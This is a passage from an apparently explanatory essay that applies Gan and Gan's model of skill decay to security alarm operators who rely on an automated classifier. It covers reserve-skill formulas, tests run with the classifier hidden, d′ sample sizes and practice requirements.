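Recovery may help an alarm station less than it appears to in the last column. A period in the model has no fixed length. If it were a month, a classifier that failed for one night would be working again before the site had rebuilt any skill, and the operator would handle the whole outage at the skill level in the "first fails" column.

Another assumption of the model is that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works. On that assumption, the strongest checker is the best choice overall, because the organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors in the long run, compared with 15.0 percent with the weakest. During failures, however, it misses 41.3 percent of errors if it has been using the strongest checker and 23.0 percent if it has been using the weakest. An intruder who learns that the classifier is down can choose that night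 to attack, so the long-run average could be badly misleading for a guarded site.

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is high for an alarm station, since it would mean treating 75 of 1,500 harmless alarms a month as threats. At rates below about 2.3 percent, a better checker can sometimes make human skill more valuable, but only while people and the checker together detect fewer than half of the errors. The original result still holds if the checker would detect at least half with only baseline help from people, as any classifier worth buying should.

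A more serious difference is that people in the model add their own evidence to the checker's. An operator can do this when a classifier only advises her, but not when it clears an alarm without showing it to her. Her skill at judging those alarms has no use while the classifier is running, however accurate the classifier is. The classifier also takes away her practice without the site deciding to cut it.

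One way to protect the site is to set a minimum detection rate for outages, regardless of how likely they are. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring an organisation to always be able to detect at least 50 percent of errors without its checker. With the two weaker checkers, the requirement adds no cost, because the organisation would have kept enough skill anyway. With the strongest, it raises the cost per period by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units. This is still well below the 1.203 for the intermediate checker, so in the model, at least, the organisation is better off with the strongest checker even after meeting the practice requirement.

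But an organisation might not do this voluntarily. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from missed errors keeps so little skill that it detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent. The owner of a nuclear plant would probably not bear all the harm from a successful attack either, which is a reason for a regulator to set the minimum.

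### Holding skill in reserve

A site might plan to retrain its operators if the classifier fails for a long time, perhaps because a software fault takes months to fix. Retraining takes time too, so operators need enough skill at the start to last until it works. Gan and Gan give a simple formula for how much:

starting skill ≥ required skill / q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training has any effect. Suppose operators lose 10 percent of their skill per period, retraining takes four periods to help, and the site needs a skill level of 1 throughout. Operators then have to start at

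1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

| Start of | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Period 2 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Period 3 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Period 4 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The exponent is three because skill declines three times before the fourth period, and retraining takes effect after that. If operators start with exactly the skill the site needs, they fall short from the second period on.

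Training that has already begun reduces the reserve needed. If a course already under way adds 0.1 in each of the next three periods, it replaces what operators lose, and a starting level of 1 is enough. A promise to start a course when the classifier fails doesn't reduce the reserve needed. Staff departures lower q for the station as a whole because people who leave take their skill with them.

The formula assumes that working by hand during the outage doesn't maintain the skill. That is too pessimistic for harmless alarms, because the operator now judges many alarms caused by rain and foxes. But she still sees almost no intruders, so her ability to recognise one could keep fading however long she works without the classifier. The reserve therefore matters most for recognising intruders. The 10 percent is only an example, and the decay rates from retention studies don't provide a reliable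 figure for this skill.

### A test with the classifier hidden

To measure operators' skill, a site has to test them on unfamiliar alarms whose causes the site already knows. Real intrusions are too rare to provide enough test cases. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among verified cases, and an alarm station could similarly plant recordings of staged intrusions among harmless alarms. The harmless alarms should include ones caused by rain, wind and animals, which the classifier normally clears, because operators would have to assess them during a classifier outage.

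The operator should see everything she would still have if the classifier failed, but not the classifier's labels, its ranking or any sign of whether it passed the alarm on. The test should also have a realistic time limit, because d′ doesn't measure whether she answered soon enough to send guards.

Suppose the site wants operators to detect 90 percent of intrusions while treating no more than 5 percent of harmless alarms as threats. The d′ they need is

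d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93

An operator who catches 95 percent of intrusions but mistakes 20 percent of harmless alarms for threats has a d′ of 2.49, which falls short.

In the model's units, the target d′ of 2.93 requires trained skill of about 8.31 (2.926² minus the baseline of 0.25). For that skill to last through the four periods in the earlier example, operators would need to start at 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4, under the reserve formula. To still detect 90 percent of intrusions in the fourth period at the same false-alarm rate, they would need to detect about 96 percent on the day the classifier fails.

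Testing the same operators with the classifier visible would show how well they use it. In the example with the intermediate checker, adding the checker raises d′² from 2.71 to 8.96, a gain of 6.25. Gan and Gan point out that the checker's own d′² on the same cases should also be 6.25, provided it gives a graded score and its evidence is independent of the person's. If the operators' d′² rises by much less than the classifier's own d′², they may be deferring to the classifier instead of combining its evidence with theirs, or both may be relying on the same clues.

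Scoring the classifier alone on recent recordings can also help staff find problems without waiting for it to crash. If its d′ drops, the cause may be a change at the site that it can't handle, such as a new gate or kind of animal.

A test like this measures skill only on the kinds of intrusion in its recordings, so recordings of people climbing the fence won't show whether operators would recognise someone cutting through it. The test also contains far more intrusions than real work does. In Sandia's experiments, people became reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, so an operator with a good d′ in the test might still dismiss a real intruder. Unannounced staged intrusions are a better way to check whether operators do this.

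### How many alarms to include

A short test gives a very rough estimate of d′. The usual approximation for its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

SE² = H(1 − H) / (n₁h₁²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂h₂²)

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of threats and harmless cases. The terms h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the bell curve at z(H) and z(F). Gan and Gan consider staff who detect 50 percent of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which gives a d′ of 1.645. With 100 cases of each kind,

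SE² = 0.0157 + 0.0447 = 0.0604

so the standard error is about 0.25. (At the target of 90 percent detection, it would be slightly higher, at about 0.27.)

A test of 200 alarms would take more than three hours at a minute each and still leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval for d′ runs from about 1.2 to 2.1. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the operator would detect 31 percent of intrusions at the lower end of that interval and 69 percent at the upper end. The test could show that this operator's d′ is well below 2.93, but it could not measure the difference precisely.

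Most of the uncertainty comes from the harmless cases. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the operator makes only about five mistakes in 100 harmless cases, so two more or fewer would change the estimated rate a lot. Harmless cases are the easier kind to collect, and using 400 instead of 100 lowers the standard error to 0.16.

Measuring a decline is harder still, because both tests contain random error. The difference between d′ scores from two tests, each with 100 cases of each kind, has a standard error of about 0.35. In the model, an operator with a d′ of 1.65 who loses 15 percent of her trained skill drops by 0.12, to about 1.53. The two tests are very unlikely to detect a loss that small.

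A site can estimate the change in skill more precisely by averaging across its operators. If 20 operators took both tests and their skill declined by similar amounts, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.08. The site would then detect the loss after two periods without practice, about 0.22, roughly four times in five. It would know that its operators were getting worse as a group, but not which of them were.

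Repeated short tests would also help. If 20 alarm operators followed Boutis and colleagues' schedule of 20 cases every two months, split evenly between intrusions and harmless alarms, together they would judge 1,200 of each in a year. The standard error would be about 0.07 for the group's average d′ and about 0.3 for a single operator's d′. The site should hold back the answers until the operator has finished each set, so that relearning doesn't inflate the score.

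A site that records both practice and scores can estimate how fast the skill fades. Over an interval with almost no practice, the survival rate q is d′² minus the baseline at the end of the interval, divided by the same difference at the start. If that difference falls from 2.46 to 2.09, q is 85 percent. A site that had measured q over several intervals would no longer have to borrow a decay rate from studies of surgery or typing.

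### More false alarms during an outage

An operator can also catch more intruders without becoming more skilled, by sending guards to more of the doubtful alarms. In Gan and Gan's simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent when the strongest checker fails. With the intermediate checker, the same change increases detection from 50.0 to 78.9 percent.

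The table shows the d′ an operator needs to detect 90 percent of intrusions at different false-alarm rates. It also shows how many harmless alarms she would treat as threats if a storm set off 1,000.

| False-alarm rate | d′ needed for 90% detection | Harmless alarms treated as threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.61 | 10 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 50 |
| 20% | 2.12 | 200 |

This option is attractive on a calm night. If 100 alarms arrive during a shift, a 20 percent rate means about 20 checks, and many might only need a colleague to take a second look at the video. If a storm sets off 1,000 alarms, the same rate means 200 checks, which could easily keep the guards so busy that they are in the wrong place when someone climbs the fence. An attacker could make this worse by setting off alarms deliberately.

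The site should therefore decide in advance how many extra checks its guards can handle and practise with that many. When alarms exceed that number, it could post guards along the fence so that detection depends less on one person at a screen. These measures reduce the skill an operator needs, but an operator with a d′ near zero would still miss most intruders unless she sent guards to most of the alarms.

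### From a test score to a practice requirement

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements from the reactor operators' rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The detection target would determine that minimum, whereas the reactor rule sets a fixed number of shifts.

An alarm station could start with 20 recorded cases every two months, along with whichever other remedies it has chosen, and measure unaided d′ before the classifier arrives and at intervals afterwards. The site would increase the practice if the operators' average fell towards 2.93, and could try less if it stayed well above that. An operator who scored clearly below the target would work alongside a qualified colleague until a second, longer test confirmed that she had recovered. The second test matters because a single low score could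 easily be bad luck.

This would keep the site safe if the tests were good enough, but it wouldn't show whether the practice was responsible for operators' scores. Scores might stay steady because the skill fades slowly anyway, or fall because a new camera made the recordings harder to judge. The Polish colonoscopy study had the same problem.

Gan and Gan propose a stronger design, in which every team eventually gets the automated checker but researchers choose the order at random, so they can compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. For instance, a company with eight nuclear sites could install its classifier at two sites every six months and test all its operators without it each time. It could also randomly assign half the operators at each site to extra drills.

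If unaided d′ fell among operators who used the classifier without drills but held steady among those who also did the drills, the company would have good evidence that the drills worked. If it held steady in both groups, the company could safely cut back on practice, at least for as long as the test had lasted. If it fell in both, the operators would need more practice or a different kind, and the separate scores for rain, animals and staged intrusions would help the company decide between them.
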